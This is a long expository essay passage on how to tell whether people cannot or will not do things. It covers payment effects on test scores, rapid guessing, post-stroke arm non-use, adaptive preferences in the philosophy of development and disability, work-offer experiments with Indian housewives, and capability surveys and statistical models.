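In 2022, Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac published three randomized experiments with 1,201 adults. They found no statistically significant effect of payment in any single experiment, but a small effect when they combined the three. Larger payments did not work better than smaller ones.

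| Estimated effect of rewards on test scores | Standard deviations | IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues, as published | 0.64 | 9.6 |
| The same data without the 1978 study | 0.47 | 7.1 |
| Also adjusted for publication bias | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| Bates and Gignac | 0.17 | 2.5 |

The last two rows agree impressively well, although the adjusted estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Warne, who works for a company that sells an online IQ test, concludes that unmotivated test-takers are no threat to such tests. That may be true of average scores. But the average gain would also be 2.5 points if nine people in ten were already trying and the tenth scored 25 points higher with a reward. The tenth person's unrewarded score would then badly underestimate what they can do.

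In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) went further and argued that effort doesn't raise cognitive scores at all. People who think a test went well tend to say afterward that they tried hard, so Bates asked participants beforehand how hard they intended to try. They all first took a short test of mentally folding paper. A randomly chosen half were then told they would earn £2 if they did better on a second version.

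Bates used payment to isolate the effect of effort, by the logic of this ratio:

$$\text{effect of effort on scores} = \frac{\text{effect of payment on scores}}{\text{effect of payment on effort}}$$

The method works only if payment affects scores solely through effort. In a study of 500 people, payment raised intended effort by 0.18 standard deviations, and the estimated effect of effort on scores was 0.04. In a second study, of 1,237 people, payment raised intended effort by 0.17 standard deviations, and the estimated effect of effort on scores was 0.27.

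Neither estimate of the effect on scores differed significantly from zero, but both were very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval in the larger study ran from −0.07 to 0.62. At the top of that range, one standard deviation more effort would add about 9 IQ points. The studies are therefore weak evidence that trying doesn't matter. Payment changed effort only slightly, perhaps because these volunteers were already trying. Those in the smaller study rated their effort at 21 out of 25 after the first test.

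Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness, and Literacy*, found a much larger effect with more money. They used Raven's matrices, a set of 36 visual puzzles. Some university students received $5 for finishing, regardless of their score, and others could earn $2 for each correct answer. The second group's accuracy was 14.2 percentage points higher, or about five more puzzles solved.

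The comparison is imperfect because the first group worked on paper and the second on a computer, though Harrison and colleagues cite evidence that this makes no difference for university students. They add that their students were used to earning good money in the laboratory and may have reacted badly to a flat $5. In that case, part of the gap would come from unusually low effort in the first group.

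Levitt, List and colleagues (2012), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, found that both financial and non-financial incentives had substantial effects in experiments with thousands of pupils. If a person doesn't respond to money, an observer could try another kind of reward before concluding that the person is unable.

Payment can also temporarily change what a person is able to do. A student who stands to win $72 may be more alert than usual and solve puzzles they couldn't solve on an ordinary afternoon. Their result may therefore overstate what they can do when little is at stake, which is what someone helping them with everyday tasks needs to know.

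### Answers too fast to be attempts

Computerized tests record how long people take to answer each question, which gives a more direct sign of effort. Someone who answers a long mathematics problem in one second hasn't worked it out. Researchers call this *rapid guessing*. They usually choose a time threshold for each question and treat any faster answer as a guess.

Welling, Zink and Gnambs (2026), in *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values*, describe a standard summary called *response time effort*. If a test has J questions, and φ<sub>j</sub> is 0 when the person answers question j faster than its threshold and 1 otherwise, then

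$$\text{RTE} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \varphi_j$$

Suppose a student answers 20 four-choice questions. They take their time over 12 and get 9 right, then rush through the other 8 and get 2 right, the number expected by chance. Their response time effort is 0.6. Their raw score is 55 percent, but they got 75 percent right on the questions where they appeared to be trying. Researchers often count a rapid guess as missing rather than wrong, since it reveals almost nothing about what the person knows.

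The threshold is hard to choose. A researcher can use the same threshold for every question, or plot the response times and look for a dip between the fast answers and the slow ones. The two groups overlap, because some people think quickly and others guess slowly. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the usual methods misclassified between 8.0 and 16.4 percent of answers.

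Their own study used simulated test-takers, so they knew which answers were guesses. Careful answers typically took about 1.8 seconds, guesses after a quick glance about 0.67 seconds, and thoughtless guesses about 0.09 seconds. Fitting two overlapping curves to the response times was the most robust method, even when the clusters of times were close together.

But a correctly identified guess can have more than one cause. Holopainen and colleagues note that some people guess because they don't care about the test, while others glance at the question, see that they can't answer it, and move on. Welling and colleagues report that rapid guessing is more common on difficult questions and among weaker test-takers, as one would expect if people often guess because they can't answer. If the student in the example rushed through 8 questions because they were too hard, the student could answer only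 9 of the 20, or 45 percent, and the 75 percent figure would be much too high.

Combining the two kinds of evidence would help. If the student slows down on those 8 questions when paid and gets most of them right, low effort was probably the problem. If they slow down and still get them wrong, they probably can't do them. If they keep guessing at the same speed, the payment may have been too small, or they may see at a glance that trying is hopeless.

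### What an arm can do and what it does

Payment leaves people free to refuse. Researchers who study recovery from stroke have used a stronger method, which is to rule out the alternative.

A stroke often weakens one arm. In a clinic, a patient may pick up a cup with that arm when a therapist asks, then go home and do nearly everything with the other. Rehabilitation researchers use the term *non-use* for this gap between what patients can do with the weakened arm when asked and what they do with it unprompted.

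The psychologist Edward Taub developed an explanation from experiments on monkeys. Surgeons cut the nerves that carry feeling from one forelimb but left the nerves that move it intact. The monkeys stopped using the limb. When experimenters tied down the good limb, the monkeys began to use the numb one, so they had been able to move it.

Taub proposed that the monkeys had learned not to try, which he called *learned non-use*. For some time after the operation, the limb did not work. Attempts to use it failed, and the monkey got its food with the other limb. By the time movement became possible again, the monkey had given up on the limb, so it never found out that the limb had recovered. Learned non-use resembles learned helplessness, except that the animal still gets what it wants by other means.

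If this account is right, monkeys that never try the numb limb and fail should not learn to stop using it. Taub and colleagues tested this by restraining the numb limb itself for three months, starting before the monkeys woke from surgery. When the restraint came off, the monkeys used the limb. This is the best evidence that learning plays a part, though it involved only a few animals, and their injury was to the limb's nerves, whereas a stroke damages the brain.

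To measure non-use, researchers compare what patients do when they can choose which arm to use with what they do when asked to use the affected one. In the Actual Amount of Use Test, a hidden camera records which arm a patient uses for everyday actions. An examiner can then ask the patient to do the same actions with the affected arm. The camera is hidden because patients may use the affected arm more if they know someone is studying it. Hiding the camera also makes the test hard to repeat, since the patient eventually learns about it.

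*A metric for characterizing the arm nonuse workspace in poststroke individuals using a robot arm* (Dennler, Cain and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeatable test. A robot arm moved a button to about 100 places in front of each of 14 stroke survivors, while a second robot gave instructions and encouragement. In the first phase, participants pressed the button with whichever hand came naturally. In the second, they had to use the affected arm. A time limit gave them little chance to think about which hand they were supposed to prefer.

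For a button at position x, the basic comparison is

$$\text{non-use}(x) = P(\text{affected arm succeeds at } x \mid \text{required}) - P(\text{patient chooses affected arm at } x \mid \text{free})$$

If a patient reaches a certain spot 90 percent of the time when required to use the affected arm, but chooses that arm only 20 percent of the time when free, the gap is 70 percentage points. If the patient fails there in both phases, the gap is zero and the spot is out of reach. Dennler and colleagues' measure also includes the time each reach takes. They found that choice of hand and reaching time varied widely between participants. Repeated sessions gave consistent results, and participants found the test easy to use.

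The second phase is essential because the first alone would not distinguish a spot the arm can't reach from one where the patient prefers to use the other arm. Effective empowerment has the same limitation as the first phase because it relies on everyday behavior.

But a gap does not show that the patient has *learned* not to use the arm. People who have never had a stroke also reach for most things on their right with their right hand. A healthy person who could press every button with either hand, and used each hand half the time, would have an average gap of 50 percentage points for each arm. A patient may also choose the stronger arm because it is faster, a sensible preference that needs no treatment. Comparing patients with healthy people and accounting for how long each arm takes can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

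Pressing a button once is also much easier than cooking a meal, because it requires no grip and the patient can rest before the next attempt. A patient might manage every reach in the laboratory and still find the arm useless after ten minutes of chopping vegetables. Similarly, a woman who climbs the stairs once with a physiotherapist watching may not be able to climb them five times a day.

### Restraining the good arm

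In *constraint-induced movement therapy*, which grew out of Taub's experiments, patients wear a padded mitt on the good hand and practice intensively with the other. The largest early test was the EXCITE trial, which Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006) reported in *Effect of Constraint-Induced Movement Therapy on Upper Extremity Function 3 to 9 Months After Stroke*.

The researchers randomly assigned 222 patients to the therapy or to usual care, which for some meant no treatment. All could still move the wrist and fingers of the affected hand a little. For two weeks, the therapy group was supposed to wear the mitt for 90 percent of their waking hours, and they practiced for up to six hours each weekday. The researchers measured how fast patients performed set tasks on request. They also asked how much patients used the arm for 30 everyday activities, on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (as much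 as before the stroke).

| Outcome | Therapy: before | Therapy: after 12 months | Usual care: before | Usual care: after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a task on request | 19.3 s | 9.3 s | 24.0 s | 17.7 s |
| Reported use in daily life (0 to 5) | 1.21 | 2.13 | 1.15 | 1.65 |

Both measures improved more with the therapy, the differences were statistically significant, and the benefit was still there a year later. This is strong evidence that the therapy helps patients like these, but much weaker evidence that they had been able to use the arm all along.

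The therapy group's average time on the test fell by half. If the mitt had only made patients use an ability they already had, they would have used the arm more at home, but their speed when tested should have stayed about the same. Some of the improvement would have come anyway, since the usual-care group also got faster. The rest suggests that many hours of practice made the arm more capable, although patients may also have held back in the first test because they expected to fail. The trial can't separate the effect of the mitt from that of the practice, because patients in the therapy group received both.

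The therapy also left a good deal of non-use. A year after two weeks of being made to use the affected arm, the average patient in the therapy group still scored close to 2 on the scale for daily life, where 2 means rarely using the arm and 3 means using it about half as much as before the stroke. Some patients' arms may have been too weak to do more. Others could probably have done more with the affected arm but found the other one quicker.

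## Adaptive preferences and the evidence for them

People who can't have something sometimes stop wanting it, and philosophers and economists call the result an adaptive preference. This differs from the case of a stroke patient who has given up on one arm but still wants a cup and picks it up with the other hand. Adaptive preferences make it harder to classify a person as unable or unwilling. The person is unwilling now, but an earlier inability may be the reason.

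### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster took his model of adaptive preferences from a fable in which a hungry fox sees ripe grapes high on a vine, finds that he can't reach them, and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asked why a society should judge its choices by how well they satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. If someone fenced off the vine, a utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would conclude that the fox had lost nothing, even though the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them.

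The fox changes his mind without deciding to, unlike people who recognize their limits and deliberately shape their wants to fit, which Elster calls *character planning*. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that this distinction is hard to draw. The fox's change can't be suspect just because it is unconscious, since people don't consciously decide to be hungry or sleepy either. Colburn argues that an adaptive preference has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it because the vine was too high.

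Suppose the woman who stays downstairs slept upstairs until her knees failed. She now says she is happy where she is. At least four histories could explain why she says this.

| What has happened | Does she want to be upstairs? | If her knees recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sour grapes: she has come to think of the upstairs rooms as cold and gloomy, without noticing why | No | She might go up, or might not |
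| Deliberate resignation: she has made the ground floor comfortable and trained herself not to think about her old room | Not much | She might reconsider |
| Changed taste: after a winter downstairs, she has found that she likes being near the garden | No | She would stay down |
| Guarded answer: she misses her room, but fears that complaining would start talk of a care home | Yes | She would go up |

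The first row is uncertain because a sour-grapes preference may or may not last. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) adds a sequel to the fable in which the grapes come within reach and the fox jumps for them. A fox with a more settled preference would not jump.

### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction

Sen used a health survey from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine, to argue against measuring welfare by how satisfied people say they are. Widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers. But Begon (2015) reports in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that only 2.5 percent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers, so a planner who assigned doctors based on people's complaints would have sent most of them to the men.

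These figures are good evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to health, but weaker evidence that the widows' wants had shrunk. A widow might have longed for better health and seen no point in mentioning it, or she might have compared herself with other widows and thought she was doing fairly well.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed Sen's approach, based her argument partly on conversations with poor women in India. One of them, Jayamma, hauled bricks at a kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her family also divided its income unfairly. Jayamma did not protest. According to Nussbaum, she knew that this was how things were and wasted no energy on getting upset or yearning for another way to live. Nussbaum thought Jayamma seemed to lack a sense of herself as a person with rights, and so did not see her treatment as a wrong.

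Nussbaum also visited a village in Andhra Pradesh where the women were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to think about their situation. Afterward they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. If someone had measured the women's welfare by their contentment, the program would have seemed to make them worse off.

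Elster judges a preference by how it formed, whereas Nussbaum judges it by what the person wants. Most adults have stopped hoping to become great opera singers or basketball players, often without noticing, and Nussbaum considers this healthy. She objects to preferences for things a person should not want, such as going without enough food. Her approach may be right for a theory of justice, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether a lack of options produced the preference.

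### Sensible choices among bad options

Baber thinks Nussbaum has misread these women. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, so people can prefer things they don't currently yearn for. On this definition, Jayamma prefers a better job, since she would eagerly accept one if somebody offered it. She has seen how life goes for women in her position, concluded that no such job is coming, and spared herself the frustration of yearning for one.

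Baber's clearest example is Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum interviewed, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti believed that the alternative was begging and sleeping in the street. Let a home without beatings be worth 10 to her, a home with occasional beatings 4, and homelessness 0. If p is her estimate of the chance that her parents' family would take her back, she does better by leaving only if

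$$10p > 4$$

At p = 0.1, leaving has an expected value of 1, so Vasanti stays. If p rises above 0.4, she leaves, though she ranks the three outcomes as before. Her family did take her back, and she chose to live with them. She had wanted to escape the beatings all along. She would have succeeded if she had tried, but she reasonably expected to fail. People with learned helplessness also expect to fail, but for other reasons.

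Baber accepts that some preferences do change under pressure. During a bank robbery in Stockholm in 1973, hostages became attached to the robbers and defended them even after being freed. But Baber thinks such cases are rare, and notes that when better options became available, the women in Nussbaum's stories took them.

This is persuasive about Vasanti, who changed her conduct as a direct result of learning about her options. The village in Andhra Pradesh is harder to interpret, because the women would have protested whether the program told them what they could ask for or persuaded them that they deserved it. Baber finds it hard to imagine them saying beforehand that they enjoyed malnutrition and dirty water. That seems right, but people can be indifferent to an improvement without enjoying what they have.

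A similar ambiguity affects surveys that ask when a husband is justified in beating his wife. In Nigeria, the share of women who said it could be justified fell from 44 percent in 2003 to 21 percent in 2013. Baber suggests that many of the women were reporting the local rules, and that their answers changed as they learned that people elsewhere live differently. A change in the women's own values would have produced the same figures.

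Some people keep their preferences even after gaining new resources. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after getting small loans, and argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains this preference satisfactorily. The chapter suggests that the explanation involves recognition from other people. If a woman's neighbors respect her mainly as an obedient wife, a loan may give her money without giving her another way to earn their respect.

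### Questioning a preference without overriding it

The philosopher Serene Khader offers a procedure for people who suspect that someone's preference is adaptive but don't want to treat that person as a dupe. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, sets out her definition. A preference is adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and others believe the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious.

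Khader warns that outsiders can make three mistakes. They may think a woman wants her situation when she is only making the best of it, as Vasanti was. They may overlook a trade-off, for instance when a woman accepts unprotected sex and the risk of HIV because refusing would anger the husband she depends on for income and safety. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

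To avoid these mistakes, Khader wants development workers to start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. She thinks people rarely give up on their own good altogether. A woman who accepts less food than her brothers may still fight for her daughter's schooling, and a development worker can build on that. Where a choice makes sense in the circumstances, Khader would change the circumstances rather than the preference.

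Talking with someone in this way can reveal facts that no record of behavior contains. A development worker could have asked Vasanti what she would do if she had somewhere else to live, and her answer would have separated what she wanted from what she thought possible. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's approach but recommends using separate words for beliefs, choices, desires and values. In Vasanti's case, only her mistaken belief needed to change.

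Khader's definition depends partly on predicting whether a person might change their mind in better conditions. A change of mind supports the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is hard to refute because someone can always say that a person who didn't change might have done so with more time or better information. Khader admits that people who continue to reject flourishing are difficult cases for her theory. The reviewer also asks why a preference should be called adaptive when it leads to a reasonable choice among bad options.

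### What disabled people say about their lives

Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they don't wish to be nondisabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the view, called the "mere-difference" view in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, that a disability makes someone different but does not by itself make them worse off. Barnes objects that Nussbaum's theory has no room for such testimony, because a theory that lists physical health and use of the senses among the basic goods has to treat a blind woman's satisfaction with her life as an adaptation to misfortune and set it aside.

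Begon agrees that Nussbaum's method risks being circular. Theorists are supposed to draw up the list of basic capabilities by consulting people with reliable preferences, but they count preferences as reliable only if those preferences agree with the list. Under this rule, no disabled person's testimony could show that the list was wrong.

Barnes would distrust only preferences that result from social wrongs, such as kidnapping or abuse. In her view, disability is a fact about who a person is, like their sex. Begon replies that disability and social wrongs often can't be separated, because much of what disabled people lose comes from how other people have arranged things. Someone in a wheelchair, for example, can get around but may be unable to enter a public building that has only steps.

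Begon proposes distinguishing two criticisms that the word "adaptive" conflates. A preference can be a bad guide to what is good for the person who has it, or to what people are entitled to. An Indian widow who gives her food to her children may judge her own interests perfectly well, if she cares more about them or expects them to support her later. But her contentment is no reason for a government to give widows less. So a theorist can disregard her preference when deciding what people are entitled to, without calling her irrational.

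Begon also replaces Nussbaum's test with a less demanding one. To give reliable testimony against a capability, a person must have had the chance to exercise it but need not value it. Begon argues that most blind and deaf people meet this condition. Barnes quotes a deafblind writer's account of experiencing the world through touch, which Begon takes as evidence that the writer could use the senses in a full and valuable way.

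This reply answers much of Barnes's complaint, but it leaves some people out. Begon classes severe paralysis and chronic pain as unavoidable losses of a basic capability. Someone who has lived with such a condition since birth can never pass the test, however carefully they have thought about their life. The test is also one-sided, because it discounts a lifelong disabled person's opinion of abilities they have never had, but not a nondisabled person's opinion of disabled lives they have never lived. People who became disabled as adults have experienced life with and without a disability, which makes their testimony especially useful, though they too may have adapted their preferences.

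When judging ability, it helps to separate what a person can do from how good her life is. A woman in a wheelchair may be the best authority on whether her life is good, but her satisfaction doesn't imply that she could climb the stairs. We also can't conclude that she is deceiving herself about her life just because she can't climb them.

### Removing the constraint

People can rarely settle by argument whether a particular woman would have taken a better option. Experimenters can find out for a large group by removing a constraint for some people, chosen at random, and counting how many take the option. In *What prevents Indian housewives from local flexible work opportunities?*, Jalota describes such an experiment, which she ran in Mumbai with the economist Lisa Ho. In urban India, 60 percent of single women aged 25 to 29 are in the labor force, but only 20 percent of married women the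 same age are, despite similar education.

Jalota and Ho randomly assigned some 3,200 housewives to be offered paid work at home, the same work at one of 35 new offices, or no work. The job was to read sentences aloud in a local language on a smartphone, to help train AI models. The offices were within five minutes' walk and allowed children, and only women worked there, under female supervisors. These conditions removed most practical reasons for refusing to work outside the home. Fifty-six percent of the women offered the job at home took it, compared with 27 percent of those offered it at an office.

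The women received one offer or the other at random, so the two groups should have been alike. At least 29 percent of the women would therefore have accepted the job at home but refused it at the office, which is at least two in five of the 73 percent who refused the office job. An observer who had seen only the office offers might have concluded that nearly three-quarters of these women did not want paid work.

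Higher pay affected take-up much less than a change of location did. The women could earn up to $60, $150 or $300 a month, and the largest sum was more than the average household's income of $250. Jalota reports that take-up did not rise with pay, while Ho's later summary of the experiment gives an increase of 8 percentage points for wages that would double household income. Jalota mentions as one possible reason that a high wage for a wife has drawbacks as well as attractions. If payment itself makes it more difficult for people to try, offering it is a poor test of their ability. In a parallel experiment, husbands responded more to pay and had no preference between home and office.

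Jalota and Ho then ran a second experiment to find out what kept women away from the offices. This time the gap in take-up between home and office jobs was 23 percentage points. One version of the home job prevented women from doing housework while they worked, and this restriction accounted for 8 points of the gap. Other versions required a two-minute visit to the office each day, and some of the women also had to wear a badge. Having to go out and be seen to work accounted for 12 points.

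The visit took only two minutes, so the women who refused it probably had a reason other than time. The drop occurred mainly in less progressive households, and a husband's permission often depended on where the job was. If a husband would physically stop his wife from going, she is unable to take the office job. If he would only sulk, she is able to take it but may not think it worth a quarrel. A woman may also believe that a good wife works at home, which could be an adaptive preference. The experiment shows that these pressures matter, but not which of the three groups each woman belongs to. Some women may simply have liked working at home, as do many people who have never faced such pressure.

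It is harder to interpret why 44 percent refused the job even when they could do it at home. Some may never have been interested in paid work, while others may have stopped wanting it after years without the chance. Relatives may also have forbidden the job, or the women may have distrusted a new employer. So if take-up rises after an experimenter removes a constraint, the constraint was holding people back, but it may have shaped what people want even if take-up doesn't rise.

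An experiment in West Bengal had a similar result. Ho, Karandikar and Jalota (2023), in *Bringing Work Home*, varied how flexible a job was across 1,670 households, and nearly half of the women outside the labor force took the most flexible version. According to the anti-poverty research center J-PAL, 69 percent of the women in the study had never worked for pay, and only 36 percent said they had the final say over whether to take a paid job. Many accepted work they had never done before, which supports Baber's view that people often want what they have never been able to pursue. This doesn't prove that they wanted the work beforehand, because an offer can also create a want.

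Researchers could learn more about people who refuse an option by letting them try it for a while and then asking them to choose again. Jalota reports that in other research, flexible digital jobs can lead women to take less flexible ones. We would expect this if the women had undervalued work they had never tried, but also if the first job taught them useful skills or their husbands got used to them working.

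### When inability changes what a person wants

The earlier calculations treated what a person can do and what they want to do as unrelated. That assumption is false when preferences are adaptive, because being unable to do something then makes people less likely to want to do it.

Suppose half of the women in a town can climb stairs, and half of those want to be upstairs. Among the women who can't climb, the wish has faded over the years until only 10 percent still have it. One woman tells her neighbor, sincerely and correctly, that she has no wish to go upstairs. The probability that she is unable to climb is now

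$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.64$$

If wants and abilities were unrelated, it would have stayed at 50 percent.

Suppose the town installs stair lifts for 100 women who can't climb stairs, and ten use them. If the women's wishes had never faded, 50 would have used them. So of the 90 who don't, 40 lost interest because of their knees and the other 50 would have been uninterested anyway. The record of who uses the lifts doesn't show which woman belongs to which group. The numbers also don't show whether the town owed the 40 a lift, which is what Nussbaum and her critics disagree about.

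The main proposals for empowering people handle adaptation differently. Effective empowerment leaves out the upper floor even if the woman stopped caring about it because of her knees. A robot that starts with a range of goals and updates their weights would make the same mistake more slowly, and if it asked her whether she cared about the upper floor, she would honestly say no. A robot with a fixed list of goals would keep valuing the upper floor on her behalf. That protects her from the effects of past limits, but the robot also disregards what she says about her own life, which Barnes objects to.

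A person's history can sometimes separate the two groups. If the woman slept upstairs happily until the month her knees failed and lost interest over the following year, her knees are the likely cause. If she instead moved her bed downstairs ten years before they failed, to be near the garden, her knees are not the likely cause. Jayamma had never been paid fairly, so her history doesn't allow this comparison. An observer would have to look at how many similar women chose fair pay when they had the option.

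## Surveys and statistical estimates of what people could do

Surveys can cover far more people than experiments can, and governments already use them to track health, schooling and housing. Most of the resulting data describe functionings, such as whether a child can read. In Sen's approach, the options people never take also matter, but these data don't record them.

Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out Sen's formal definition. Suppose a person can obtain any bundle of goods x from a set X and can use those goods in any way f from a set F. If c(x) stands for the useful characteristics of the goods, the capability set is

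$$Q = \{\, b : b = f(c(x)) \text{ for some } f \in F \text{ and some } x \in X \,\}$$

Each b is a full description of what the person does and is. If x includes a bicycle, one f might be riding it to work and another leaving it in the shed. A survey can record the b that happened and perhaps the bicycle, but not the other ways its owner could have used it. Researchers have therefore asked people about their options or estimated them from what people achieve.

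### Asking people directly

*Capabilities and achievements* (Anand and van Hees, 2006) was an early attempt to estimate what people could do. Schokkaert describes it as distinguishing what people had achieved in a few areas of life from the scope they had to achieve it.

*The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) presents a survey with more than 60 indicators, based on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities. In the United Kingdom, 1,048 people completed it in February 2005. Some items are about options, such as whether people agree with "I am free to express my political views". Others cover how often people use their imagination, or whether they have recently thought of themselves as worthless. Answers to these other items don't show whether people lack options, because someone may be able to use their imagination but rarely do so, or may have many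 options and still feel worthless.

The researchers tested whether the indicators were related to life satisfaction, which people rated on a seven-point scale. Among the 559 people in the full analysis, the indicators together accounted for 61 percent of the variation in satisfaction. Two of the strongest indicators were feeling that one plays a useful part in things and not feeling worthless. A one-step improvement on either of these four-point scales was associated with about a third of a point more satisfaction.

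This is weak evidence that the survey measures what people can do. Feeling useful is close to being satisfied, so the two would go together whatever options people had. Having options may also make people happy, or happy people may rate their options more favorably. To check for this, Anand and colleagues controlled for personality, and most of the links remained. That rules out a cheerful personality as the whole explanation, but a temporary good mood could still explain the links.

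Researchers in Oxford later developed a shorter questionnaire from this line of work, the 16-item OxCAP-MH, for people with mental illness. Health economists also use the ICECAP-A, which has five questions covering feeling settled and secure, love and friendship, independence, achievement, and enjoyment. *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains that phrases such as "I am able to" and "I can have" are meant to draw out capability. People answer each question by choosing one of four levels, from full capability to none.

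The answers are fairly stable. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (2014), Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues gave people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and found moderate consistency, somewhat lower than for questions about health. In a Dutch study of 1,002 people, *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities*, 252 answered again after two weeks, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.79. But stable answers can be wrong, because a woman who mistakenly believes she can't climb the stairs will probably still believe it two weeks later.

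A better test is whether the answers reflect people's freedom more than their happiness. *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* compared the questionnaire with separate questions about freedom. ICECAP-A answers were more closely related to freedom than measures of happiness and health were, but the difference was generally small and the statistical evidence for it weak. The questionnaire probably reflects people's options to some extent, but how much is unclear, especially since the freedom questions were also self-reports.

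The Dutch study also found a strong correlation with self-efficacy, the belief that one can succeed at what one tries. This could be because confident people really can do more, or because the questionnaire records what people think they can do. In the second case, someone with learned helplessness would answer "unable" about things they would manage if they tried, and someone who had adapted to a narrow life might report no lack of options.

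Part of the difficulty is that "can have" is an odd phrase for some of these goods. People know whether they have love and friendship, but they may never have considered how much they *could* have, and may instead report how much they do have. *Do capability and functioning differ?* describes a redesigned ICECAP-A that makes the distinction hard to miss by asking people, for each area of life, both what they are able to do and what they do. A man who says that he could be fully independent but is not may prefer to rely on his family, or he may overestimate himself. If he gives the same low answer to both questions, he may be unable to do more, or he may have judged his ability by what he does.

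Even accurate answers can't always be added up. Schokkaert discusses the economist Kaushik Basu's objection that what one person can do depends on what others choose. Suppose a town offers ten places on a computer course and nobody has applied. Each of 100 residents can truthfully say that they could take the course, but if they all applied, 90 would be turned away.

### Recording why an option went unused

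Describing everything a person could have done is impossible in practice, so some researchers try to describe less. Sen wrote *x*/S for choosing *x* from the set S. With this notation, fasting and starving can be treated as different achievements, which Sen called *refined functionings*. A survey can also list "exercising choice over what one eats" as a separate functioning, alongside being well nourished.

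Schokkaert thinks this approach is more promising for empirical work than trying to measure whole capability sets. To describe the woman who stays downstairs in this way, a researcher needs to know whether she could have gone up, but not whether she could also have learned Portuguese. Her neighbor, however, doesn't know whether she could have gone up. Schokkaert notes that the example of fasting and starving assumes the surroundings provide enough clues to tell the two apart. A full refrigerator is a clue that someone who isn't eating could eat, but there are fewer clues to whether someone's knees would let her climb the stairs.

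Anand and colleagues use people's stated reasons as clues to whether they are unable or unwilling to do something. One of their survey questions is whether people normally meet friends or family for a drink or a meal at least once a month. People who say no choose a reason, and the researchers convert each answer into a score.

| Answer | How the survey scores it |
|---|---|
| Yes | Capable |
| No, because of lack of money | Not capable |
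| No, because I do not have the time | Capable |
| No, because I choose not to | Capable |
| No, for some other reason | Capable |

Someone who stays home by choice gets the same score as someone who goes out, as the theory requires. The survey treats eating meat or fish the same way, so a vegetarian counts as capable of being well nourished and a person who can't afford these foods does not.

But the list recognizes only one obstacle. A woman who never meets her friends because she can't get down her front steps would have to tick "some other reason", and the survey would count her as capable. Lack of time is also ambiguous. A single mother with two jobs and a man who spends every weekend playing golf could both give that answer. Adding more reasons to the list, such as poor health or a relative's objection, could fix the scoring, though people would still have to know their reasons and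 be willing to give them.

Five of the survey's items ask for reasons in this way. In the full analysis, none of them had a statistically significant link with life satisfaction, whereas feeling useful did. A good measure of ability need not predict life satisfaction, so this result doesn't count against the five items. It does suggest that life satisfaction is a poor criterion for choosing which questions to keep.

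### Capability as a hidden cause of achievements

A statistician can treat capability as a hidden quantity that influences several visible achievements, and estimate it from those achievements instead of asking people what they can do. Krishnakumar and Ballon (2008), in *Estimating basic capabilities*, used this approach to estimate two capabilities, for knowledge and for decent living conditions, among 5,313 Bolivian children aged 7 to 14 enrolled in primary school. The indicators of knowledge were whether a child could read and write, the level of schooling reached, and whether the child was behind for their age.

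The model has two sets of equations:

$$\Gamma y^{*} + Bx + \varepsilon = 0$$

$$y = \Lambda y^{*} + Dw + \zeta$$

In the first equation, y\* stands for the hidden capabilities, which can influence each other through Γ and also depend on supply factors x, such as the number of schools in the district. The second equation describes how capabilities turn into achievements y. It includes demand factors w, such as the child's number of siblings and whether the child works. The terms ε and ζ cover everything else. For yes-or-no achievements such as literacy, the second equation gives an underlying score, and the child counts as literate when the score is above zero.

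The results were mostly plausible. Each capability raised the other, and children did better at school if their siblings were also enrolled. The number of schools in the district had the strongest positive influence on knowledge capability, followed by the mother's education. The father's education had no detectable effect. The Potosí region ranked fifth of nine for knowledge capability but last for educational achievement. Krishnakumar and Ballon suggest that such a gap might mean people are not fully using their opportunities.

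This interpretation assumes that supply factors affect what a child can achieve, while demand factors affect only how much of that the child does achieve. The data don't determine which variables belong in which group. Child labor, for example, is classed as a demand factor, so if a boy falls behind because he has to work, the model treats him as having an opportunity and making poor use of it. One could just as well say that he never had the opportunity.

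The variables used to estimate capability can also reflect tastes. Krishnakumar and Ballon include the mother's education in the capability equation partly as a sign of how much people value education. If a girl reads well because her family cares about reading, the model may therefore give her a higher capability score.

The problem is more general than the choice of one variable. Suppose a child's achievements depend on capability c and on the family's enthusiasm for schooling t, so that achievement j is

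$$y_j = \lambda_j (c + t) + \zeta_j$$

If the ζ terms are unrelated to one another and to c and t, the covariance between any two achievements j and k is

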